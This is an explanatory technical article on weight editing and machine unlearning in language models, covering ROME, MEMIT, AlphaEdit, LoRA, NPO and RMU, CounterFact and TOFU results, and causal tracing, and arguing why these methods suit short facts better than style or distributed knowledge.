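# Why weight edits and partial-tuning unlearning work better on short facts than on style and distributed knowledge

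## What is a weight edit, and what kinds of content can it target?

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. What it learned from its training text is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no list of facts that an editor could open and correct. Model editing and machine unlearning are two lines of research on changing the weights after training. Model editing tries to change the model's answer to some question, while machine unlearning tries to make the model behave as if it had not learned certain content. Training a new model on corrected data would achieve both goals, but it costs too much to repeat for every error, privacy request or copyright claim.

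Researchers developed the best-known editing methods on short facts, such as which city a landmark is in. These methods work less well on long passages, whole subjects and writing style, partly because of how a model turns text into a prediction and partly because of the content itself.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. For a single position, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step as

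h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many writers say "feed-forward network"). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

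An attention head reads the residual stream at the current position and all earlier ones, while an MLP layer processes each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Only attention, therefore, moves information between positions. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", early attention heads combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one name at the position of "Tower". MLP layers then add information associated with that name, including the city. Later attention heads move the city to the position of "in", where the model predicts the next token. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) calls the middle stage "fact lookup" and the last stage "attribute extraction", following earlier work that traced how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

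Most of this work consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. In the standard design, each layer has four matrices in attention and two in the MLP. The first MLP matrix expands the vector, commonly to four times as many entries. A nonlinear function then damps some entries and passes others, and the second matrix, called the output matrix, returns the vector to its original size. Editing researchers call the vector that enters the output matrix a key and the vector that comes out a value. (Attention also has "keys" and "values", but those are different vectors.) Most fact edits try to change the output matrix so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" yields a value that leads the model to place it in another city.

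### Changing a few weights

A weight edit changes one or a few weight matrices to alter a chosen output. The editor uses an equation to calculate what to add to each matrix. The best-known edit adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a single column and a single row, to one MLP output matrix. Partial tuning is further training in which only some layers, components or added matrices can change. The researcher chooses which parts can change, and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used in ordinary training, finds the change. Guo and colleagues, for instance, update only the weights in a selected set of components. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, measure their unlearning loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it.

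Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the form of partial tuning that readers will meet most often. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix W₀ and train an added product:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. In GPT-3, where d is 12,288, a d-by-d matrix has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 1 have 24,576 in total. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt the model to a task. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and later subtract it to restore the original model.

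LoRA trains few parameters, but the resulting change is not necessarily local. The product BA can alter every entry of W₀, and practitioners usually add such products to every layer. Because LoRA limits the rank of the change rather than its location, results from LoRA may not hold for methods that train only two layers, or vice versa.

### Three objectives for unlearning

Unlearning starts with a forget set of examples whose influence should be removed and a retain set whose influence should be kept. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. Since retraining is usually impractical, practitioners approximate it by training the existing model a little further on a new objective, which is the quantity that training minimizes. The choice of objective is separate from the choice of which weights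 to update. For example, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) independently tunes which layer the loss is measured at and which layers are updated.

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true continuation of an example. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising the average of log p. But log p has no lower bound, and the gradient does not shrink even after the model has stopped producing the text, so the weights keep changing and the model loses general ability too. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Most users therefore add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set.

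Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO) puts a floor under the loss by comparing p with q, the probability that the original model gave to the same text:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/q)^β)

The average runs over the forget set, and β is a positive constant. As p falls towards zero, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero. The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2(p/q)^β / (1 + (p/q)^β). At the start, p equals q and this factor is 1. With β = 1, it drops to about 0.18 when p is a tenth of q and to about 0.02 when p is a hundredth of q, so examples that the model has already unlearned hardly move the weights. As β shrinks towards zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

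Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and scrambles the vectors inside the model. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as a sum of two terms:

RMU loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

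Here h(x) is the hidden vector for text x at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the same vector in the frozen original model, u is a fixed random direction, c sets the target vector's length, and α balances the two terms. The first term moves the hidden vectors for all forget-set text toward one meaningless point, while the second keeps the vectors for other text close to their original values. For forget-set text, later layers then receive almost no information specific to the input, so the model tends to answer forget-set questions wrongly or in gibberish.

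### Five kinds of target

The smallest target is a single association, which is a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in" and "Paris". The right answer is a token or two long, and an editor can choose the replacement, such as "Rome", in advance.

A memorised passage is text that the model can reproduce word for word, such as the opening page of a Harry Potter novel. This requires several hundred correct predictions in a row, each based on the words before it. The output can still be checked against an exact text.

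Knowledge of a book or subject extends beyond the wording of any one text. A model may explain who betrays whom in a novel without quoting a line. For subjects, the standard example is the WMDP benchmark, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues commissioned as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their forget set for biosecurity consists of research papers, and the unlearning method has no access to the questions, so it has to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a sample of it.

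*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists authorial style among the things that regulators or ethical rules may require a developer to remove. A good description of a rainy bus stop in the manner of Hemingway has short declarative sentences and few adjectives, but it need not contain any fact about Hemingway or any sentence he wrote. A request for such a description has no single correct continuation, so an editor has no object to swap for another.

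The last target is a behavioural trait, such as a tendency to produce abusive language. A trait can appear on any subject and comes in degrees. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that removing toxicity calls for a different objective from removing dangerous knowledge, partly because an RMU-like loss did little against toxicity in their tests.

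### Four senses of "distributed"

A common explanation is that the larger targets are hard to edit because their content is "distributed". The word covers four separate properties, each of which makes editing difficult in a different way.

Content may be spread over many weights. Atil and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers based on a direction in the model's internal vectors, to detect toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction changed a lot from layer to layer, and at the layer whose weights they plotted, it drew on many dimensions. This suggests that altering a single neuron would achieve little, although the probes measure activations and so give only indirect evidence about the model's weights.

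Content may also be spread over many positions in the text. A model produces the Eiffel Tower's location at one point in a sentence, but it recites a page over hundreds of positions. Each position has its own keys, and an edit fitted to one key may leave the others unchanged. Style is also spread out, since it affects nearly every choice of word.

A third property is how widely the content is repeated across training sources. Thousands of web pages, for example, mention where the Eiffel Tower stands. Jia and colleagues ran their experiments on an unnamed fantasy novel instead of the more usual *Harry Potter*, which appears so widely in English datasets that it may not represent typical copyrighted content. The forget set for such widely repeated content is nearly always incomplete.

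Finally, different pieces of content may share weights. Guo and colleagues distinguish the components that look up an athlete's sport from the extraction components that bring such an attribute to the answer position. Many facts rely on the same extraction components, so changing those components to edit one fact can disturb others.

Content can have one of these properties without the others. The Eiffel Tower's location is very widely repeated, yet it occupies one position in a sentence, and an edit to one matrix can change the answer. A private letter that occurs once in the training data has a single source but covers hundreds of positions. Extraction components can be few in number and still be shared by a great many facts. Calling style distributed without specifying the sense therefore does not explain why it should resist a small edit.

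### The three standard tests

Researchers judge a fact edit by three scores, which became standard with the CounterFact dataset in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). CounterFact consists of deliberately false edits, so that a model cannot pass by having known the answer already. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) works through the scores for an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

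| Test | Example prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the edited prompt (efficacy) | The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome is more probable than Paris |
| Paraphrase success | The location of the Eiffel Tower is | Rome is more probable than Paris |
| Specificity (neighbourhood score) | The Louvre is in | Paris is more probable than Rome |

CounterFact makes its neighbourhood prompts difficult by choosing other subjects for which the old answer is true. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reproduces an example in which the edit changes the singer Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London. One neighbour is Leibniz, who also worked in Vienna, and the model's answer about him should stay the same. The model's internal vectors for such subjects are close to the edited subject's, so an imprecise edit is likely to change its answers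 about them too.

All three scores compare only two probabilities. If the edited model gives Rome 2 per cent, Paris 1 per cent and some third word 60 per cent, the edit passes the first test even though the model would normally print the third word. The tests also require an old object and a new one. An editor can run them on any association, but Hemingway's style and a tendency to insult people have no equivalent pair of words, so researchers working on those targets have to devise other measures. This makes scores hard to compare across the five kinds of target.

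Unlearning has its own two metrics: forget quality, which Zhang and colleagues measure against a retrained model, and utility on everything else. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question does well on the first in a sense but fails the second. Many studies add a relearning test to check whether the content was removed or only suppressed. Guo and colleagues retrain an edited model on half of the edited facts and check whether the old answers return for the other half.

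### Removing data and removing what follows from it

Jia and colleagues distinguish data-level unlearning from knowledge-level unlearning. Data-level unlearning is meant to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the exact documents in the forget set. Knowledge-level unlearning is meant to erase everything a model could learn or derive from those documents. Data-level unlearning suits a request to delete personal data, but knowledge-level unlearning is closer to what people want when they worry about copyright or weapons.

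Retraining without the documents achieves data-level unlearning by definition, but it can fail entirely to remove the knowledge. If a developer retrains a model without a certain novel but leaves reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction in the data, the new model can still retell the story. Removing the knowledge can also go further than data-level unlearning requires. If the forget set is one web page that gives the location of the Eiffel Tower, correct data-level unlearning changes almost nothing, so a model that could no longer name Paris would have lost too much.

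Jia and colleagues defend testing on related material, even when the request covers only the forget set, because language models generalise and a document's influence reaches well past its own sentences. They would expect a model that has unlearned a novel to do worse on fan fiction based on it. Their argument is persuasive when the request concerns a capability, as with weapons. It is weaker when someone wants one email deleted, because a model that matches one retrained without the email has met the request in full.

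Nobody can say exactly where knowledge-level unlearning should stop, which also makes it difficult. Much of what a model could infer from papers on dangerous viruses is ordinary virology. Li and colleagues set the boundary by hand, keeping general biology and removing expert knowledge that leads towards weapons. The boundary is even harder to set for an author's style. A developer can list the author's books, but a model may still learn to imitate the style fairly well from parodies, critics' descriptions and other writers with similar habits.

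## How does an edit to one matrix change one fact?

To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an editor has to find the tower's key, find a value that makes the model answer "Rome", and change the output matrix to link the two. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in 2022, with a procedure for each step. The last step is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and one can use that solution to work out which other facts the edit will disturb.

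### The output matrix as a store of keys and values

ROME treats an MLP output matrix W as a table that pairs keys with values. For every stored key k and its value v, Wk should be close to v. If the columns of a matrix K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values, the best W is the one that minimises ‖WK − V‖², the sum of the squared errors over all pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

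WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Training does not solve this equation, so the table is an idealisation, but a fairly harmless one, because the equation holds automatically if V is defined as W's current outputs for K. Keeping the errors small then means changing those outputs as little as possible. The calculation doesn't require the individual keys, only C = KKᵀ, a square matrix that records how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Nobody can list all of a model's keys, but running a sample of Wikipedia text through the model gives a good enough estimate of C.

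### Finding the key and the new value

The key, k*, comes from the last token of the subject, because causal tracing singled out the middle MLP layers at that token. The editor runs the model on texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and records the vector that enters W at "Tower". Because the words before the name affect this vector, the editor averages it over 50 texts, each with a different random string of 2 to 10 tokens before the name.

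The new value, v*, is a vector found by gradient descent with every weight frozen. The editor replaces the MLP layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector and adjusts it until the model gives "Rome" a high probability after "The Eiffel Tower is in". A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location but the model still describes it as a tower. The search needs only the probability of the answer, so it works without any knowledge of how the model represents cities.

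### Solving for the change

The new matrix Ŵ should return exactly v* for k* and otherwise disturb the stored pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

This is a standard problem for Lagrange multipliers. Let Λ be a column of multipliers, one for each entry of v*. Setting the derivative of ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*) with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, removes V:

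(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

C is symmetric, so if it has an inverse,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The constraint fixes Λ. Multiplying both sides by k* gives v* = Wk* + Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and therefore

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix returns now, and the denominator is a single number. The added matrix, Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, is the rank-one change that gives ROME its name.

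### How far the edit moves other keys

Multiplying the added matrix by any other key k shows what happens to that key's value:

shift = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the same for every key, so an edit moves values along a single line. The fraction, or key overlap, determines how far each value moves. It equals 1 for k* and 0 for a key whose value the edit doesn't change. When it is negative, the value moves in the opposite direction.

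A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that at first every key returns itself. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 2). The gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), the denominator is 1, and the new matrix is

Ŵ = [0 0; 2 1]

with a semicolon between its rows. The edited key (1, 0) now returns (0, 2), as required. The key (0, 1) has zero overlap with k* and still returns (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its value moves by 0.6 × (−1, 2) = (−0.6, 1.2), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2). That it lands exactly on v* is an accident of these numbers, but in a real model a neighbour that moved this far would probably give the new answer too.

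With C equal to the identity, the overlap depends only on the keys' lengths and the angle between them. With a realistic C, it also depends on which directions the stored keys occupy. Suppose k* is (0.6, 0.8) and the other key is (1, 0). With the identity, the overlap is 0.6. If the stored keys lie mostly along the first direction, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, the overlap falls to (0.6/9) / (0.36/9 + 0.64), or about 0.1. The edit now acts mostly along the second direction, where it disturbs fewer stored keys.

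*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives the same overlap fraction and concludes that, because the gap cannot be zero when there is something to edit, an edit has no side effects only if its overlap with every unrelated key is zero. A useful edit also needs a large overlap with the keys that the same subject produces in other sentences, or it will work only in the original wording. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) bounds both overlaps and argues that the keys in current models cannot meet both requirements, even in an idealised case where the edit leaves the stored pairs intact.

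ROME works well on single facts by the standard scores. In the 2022 CounterFact tests on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), it scored 100.0 per cent on the edited prompt, 96.4 on paraphrases and 75.4 on specificity, compared with 78.1 on specificity for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 100.0 on the edited prompt, but its specificity fell to 40.4. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move kept specificity at 70.3 but scored only 48.7 on paraphrases.

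Generated text showed the same difference. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the ROME-edited model wrote that he collaborated with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, a mistake the unedited model also made. With two other editing methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist. Fifteen volunteers compared samples from 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

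### MEMIT: thousands of facts over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its side effects add up. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Performance held up for 10 edits and began to degrade by 32. After 10,000 edits, all three scores were about 50 per cent, which is chance level because each test compares two words.

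Their replacement, MEMIT, drops the requirement that each new pair fit exactly. It minimises the squared errors on the old pairs and the new pairs together, which gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the matrix to add, the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the new values and the values the matrix currently returns for those keys. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text, where the constant λ, typically 15,000, sets how much the old pairs count. For a single edit, the formula moves the value of k* only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way to the new value, where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, s is 1, so the value moves halfway, to (0.5, 1). A smaller λ brings the result closer to ROME's.

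MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less damage. For each fact, it first finds a vector that produces the new answer when placed in the residual stream at layer 8. It then assigns layer 3 a sixth of the distance to that vector. After recalculating the activations, it assigns layer 4 a fifth of the remaining distance, layer 5 a quarter of what then remains, and so on, until layer 8 gets all that is left. If every layer delivered its portion exactly, each would contribute one sixth of the total.

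With 10,000 CounterFact edits inserted together, MEMIT scored 98.9 per cent on the edited prompts, 88.6 on paraphrases and 73.7 on specificity, which was 83.5 before editing. On the larger GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, the scores were 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better to paraphrases, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint. Every editing method they tested had difficulty changing which sport an athlete plays. Mixing two kinds of relation in one batch neither helped nor hurt.

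Someone who maintains a model would more often make edits as the need arises. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J, adding facts one by one from a set of 2,000. MEMIT's specificity fell continuously as the edits accumulated, and it lost a little over a third as many of its own earlier edits as ROME did.

### AlphaEdit: confining the change to unused directions

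Through C, ROME and MEMIT already favour directions that stored keys seldom use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turn that preference into a rule. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are the directions along which the keys vary, together with an eigenvalue for each that measures how much the keys use it. A projection matrix P keeps only the directions with eigenvalues close to zero. The editor multiplies every change by P before adding it, so that

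(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

For new keys K₁ with gaps R, and keys Kₚ from earlier edits that should also stay put, the change to add is

RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. It comes from a penalty on the size of the change.

Suppose that all the stored keys lie along (0, 1) and the editor wants to change the value for (0.6, 0.8). P keeps the first coordinate and discards the second. Without the projection, and with C equal to the identity, the edit would shift the value of the stored key (0, 1) by 0.8 of the gap. With the projection, that value does not shift. But the whole change must then come through the first coordinate, so the value of the key (1, 0) moves by 0.6/0.36, or about 1.7, times the gap instead of 0.6 times. AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the edit reduces this effect, but the projection can still increase the change to keys outside the sample while protecting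 the keys in it.

The protection is also approximate. Eigenvalues in a real model are rarely exactly zero, so requiring exact zeros might leave no directions in which to edit. Fang and colleagues therefore allow edits in every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01.

The following table collects CounterFact scores in per cent. "Specificity before" is the unedited model's score.

| Editor and model | Edits | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Specificity | Specificity before |
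|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J (2022) | One at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| ROME, GPT-J (2022) | 10,000 in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J (2022) | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B (2024) | 2,000 in sequence | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B (2024) | 2,000 in sequence | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B (2024) | 2,000 in sequence | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |
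| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B (2026 rerun) | 2,000 in sequence | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B (2026 rerun) | 5,000 in sequence | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 89.5 |

AlphaEdit clearly beats the older editors on Llama 3, where the sequential edits came in batches of 100. On GPT-J, MEMIT did nearly as well on the edited prompts (98.6 per cent against AlphaEdit's 99.8), and AlphaEdit's main gain was in specificity, from 63.6 to 75.5. But AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama 3 still fell by more than 21 points. The proof that preserved knowledge stays the same covers only keys that fit the sample, and the keys of many neighbours in CounterFact evidently don't fit it.

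The last two rows come from Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the published scores at 2,000 edits but found a collapse at 5,000 on all four models they tested with that many edits. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J's score on the edited prompts was back at 97.8, and they leave open whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit transferred well to Qwen2.5 3B, scoring 99.8 per cent on the edited prompts, but reached only 45.3 on Gemma 2 2B. This is probably because Gemma 2 rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the vector added differs from the one the editor calculated.

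Suresh and Hariharan's most troubling finding is that the edited models often wrote incoherently, even where all three probability scores in the table matched the original paper's. They found a fault in the text-generation code and replaced it, but the incoherence persisted, and they could not determine whether the edits or some remaining fault had caused it.

Another way to reduce interference is to adjust the new values and leave the keys alone. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) proves that if the gaps of two edits are at right angles, so are the matrices that the edits add, so the two changes don't reinforce each other. The keys still overlap as much as before, so by the shift formula the second edit still moves the first one's value, but at right angles to the change that the first edit made.

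### What kind of content fits the method

The editor must choose a token at which to read k*, so the calculation starts from a recognisable subject. The choice is easy for the Eiffel Tower. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements, which lack a named entity, so it uses the last token of the phrase that describes the action. A request to describe a rainy bus stop in Hemingway's style may contain no suitable phrase. The editor could use the name "Hemingway" when it appears, but the edit would then target how the model responds to that name, and a prompt for short declarative sentences and few adjectives would produce different keys.

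The subject must also have a key that stays similar in every sentence where the fact matters. Names do not always have such a key. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, for instance, the decisive lookup happened at "Windows" rather than at the last word of the name. Reversing a sentence changes the subject and therefore the key, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

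A stable key identifies the subject much better than the relation, so edits to two facts about the same subject can interfere with each other. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to edit pairs of facts in GPT-J. When both facts concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, its maximum, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. The shift formula predicts this, because when the overlap is near 1, the second edit moves the first fact's value by almost the full gap. Editing the Eiffel Tower's city and then its architect is therefore harder than editing the cities of two towers.

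Finally, the answer must be short and known in advance, because the editor searches for one vector, at one position, that makes the wanted words probable. This is easier for a single word such as "Rome" than for a page of text, which would all have to follow from the same vector. MEMIT's list of edits also cannot contain two different answers for the same subject and relation. Meng and colleagues state that their representation does not cover spatial or temporal reasoning, or mathematical, linguistic and procedural knowledge. Writing style, if it counts as knowledge, belongs with the linguistic and procedural kinds.

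### Making a refusal the new answer

An edit needs a new answer, so deleting a fact usually means using a refusal or an empty phrase as that answer. The editor searches for a v* that makes the model reply "I don't know", and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Afterwards the key for "Eiffel Tower" no longer leads to Paris, but the formula does not erase Paris from other layers or from keys that overlap little with this one.

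Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, compared five editors with four unlearning methods on this task. One dataset held 217 questions about real authors and world facts, which the models had learned in pretraining, and the forget set was 40 of them. The other, PISTOL, held 400 questions about invented contracts. They first fine-tuned the models on all 400 and then tried to remove 20. Their main score, Rouge-1, measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply. It should be near 0 on the forget set and stay high on the retain set. Before unlearning, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.82 on the real-world facts and 1.0 on the contracts. Its scores afterwards were:

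| Method | Facts: forget | Facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The editor WISE stores its changes in a side memory separate from the main weights. Gradient difference adds a retain-set term to gradient ascent, and Direct Preference Optimization here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" answers. On the pretrained facts, AlphaEdit offered the best balance and was also the most robust when GPT-4 reworded the questions. Its forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while the score for gradient difference rose from 0.30 to 0.42.

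On the invented contracts, AlphaEdit destroyed most of the information it should have kept. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. A simpler explanation may be that AlphaEdit's usual projection protects keys sampled from Wikipedia, which doesn't include these contracts.

The forget score counts any reply without the correct words as forgetting, even if the reply is nonsense. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model produced strange tokens in some replies when it should have refused. To improve these replies, Li, Wang and colleagues had the model write a refusal tailored to each question before editing, then used that refusal as the target for the edit. Twenty human raters found that the resulting answers fitted the questions better.

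ROME and MEMIT broke the model in the main comparison, much as ROME had in the earlier tests with many edits. Both did better when the researchers joined five questions into a single prompt, which reduced 80 edits to 16. This works only for refusals, because different questions can share one refusal. The researchers scored each method by subtracting its forget score from 1 and adding its retain score, so a perfect result is 2 and a broken or unchanged model gets about 1. With the joined prompts, ROME scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, close to AlphaEdit's 1.636 and slightly above gradient difference at 1.596.

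Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter test. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and made one edit for each question in a forget set containing a tenth of the benchmark. Because the authors are invented, a Llama 2 7B model trained only on the other nine tenths could serve as the reference for perfect forgetting. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model with this reference model. A value above 0.05 means the test detects no significant difference. A second score, model utility, measures performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The reference model scores 0.614 on it.

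They tried three new answers for each question: the single word "dummy", a plausible wrong answer, and a reply written by GPT-4 that acknowledges the topic but reveals nothing. With "dummy", ROME passed with a forget quality of 0.121. But its utility was only 0.153, and its Rouge score on questions about the retained authors was 0.089, compared with 0.976 for the reference model. It had removed nearly everything similar to the forget set as well as the forget set itself. With the two longer kinds of answer, ROME damaged the model so badly that it returned nothing for many questions. This is consistent with ROME working best with short answers, although the large number of edits must have contributed to the damage.

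WISE preserved a utility of about 0.61 with all three targets but never came near the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, partly because the version tested did not apply its edits when generating text. The best combination was IKE with plausible wrong answers, which had a forget quality of 0.249 and a utility of 0.473. IKE adds examples of the new answer to the prompt and changes no weights, so anyone who can run the model without those examples can still access the original knowledge. None of the four standard unlearning methods passed the test. Gradient difference had the highest utility of the four, at 0.589, but its forget quality was about 10⁻²⁵.

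Even if the model had passed the test, it might still have held the knowledge. Hossain and Kagal cite Patil and colleagues (2023), who used ROME and MEMIT to delete sensitive facts from a model and then recovered them by reading its hidden states and by rephrasing the questions.

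## Does it matter which part of the network is changed?

ROME and MEMIT change MLP layers in the first third of GPT-J's 28 layers. These layers were chosen with the help of causal tracing, an experiment that aims to find where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt. Tests have since shown that, by the usual measure of success, the layers where tracing finds a fact are not necessarily the best ones to edit. One simple explanation for the contrast between facts and style is that a fact sits in a few layers that an editor can find, while style does not. That explanation assumes that the layers found by tracing are the best ones to edit, which the tests contradict.

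### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a prompt and then repairs the model's internal vectors a few at a time, to see which repairs bring the right answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run GPT-J on the intact prompt and save the vectors at every position and layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
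2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one position and layer overwrite the noisy vector with the saved one. The later layers then continue from the repaired vector.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, and do the same for every other position and layer.

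The result is a grid of tracing effects. Hase and colleagues express each one as a fraction of the probability lost:

tracing effect = (p repaired − p noisy) / (p intact − p noisy)

If a repair raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. Repairing a wider band of layers has a larger effect, so researchers usually repair several adjacent layers at once. In their main tests, Hase and colleagues repair the outputs of five MLP layers at a time, so the effect they report for layer 6 covers layers 4 to 8.

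Tracing tests the model's vectors without changing its weights. A large effect means that the repaired vectors contain enough information for the rest of the model to produce the answer. It does not show which weights supplied that information, because the vectors at any layer depend on every earlier layer.

Averaged over many facts, the effects for MLP layers were largest in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually, the effects for many of them peaked outside layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 counting from zero), the range that MEMIT edits. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, but ROME and MEMIT still edit such facts successfully.

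### Tracing strength does not predict edit success

Hase and colleagues compared the two results fact by fact to find out whether tracing could guide an editor. They started from about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only the 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6 and, in separate trials, at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28.

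Their measure of success is stricter than CounterFact's comparison between two words. They divide the increase in the new answer's probability by the largest increase possible. An edit that raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 90 per cent. ROME averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last, layer 28.

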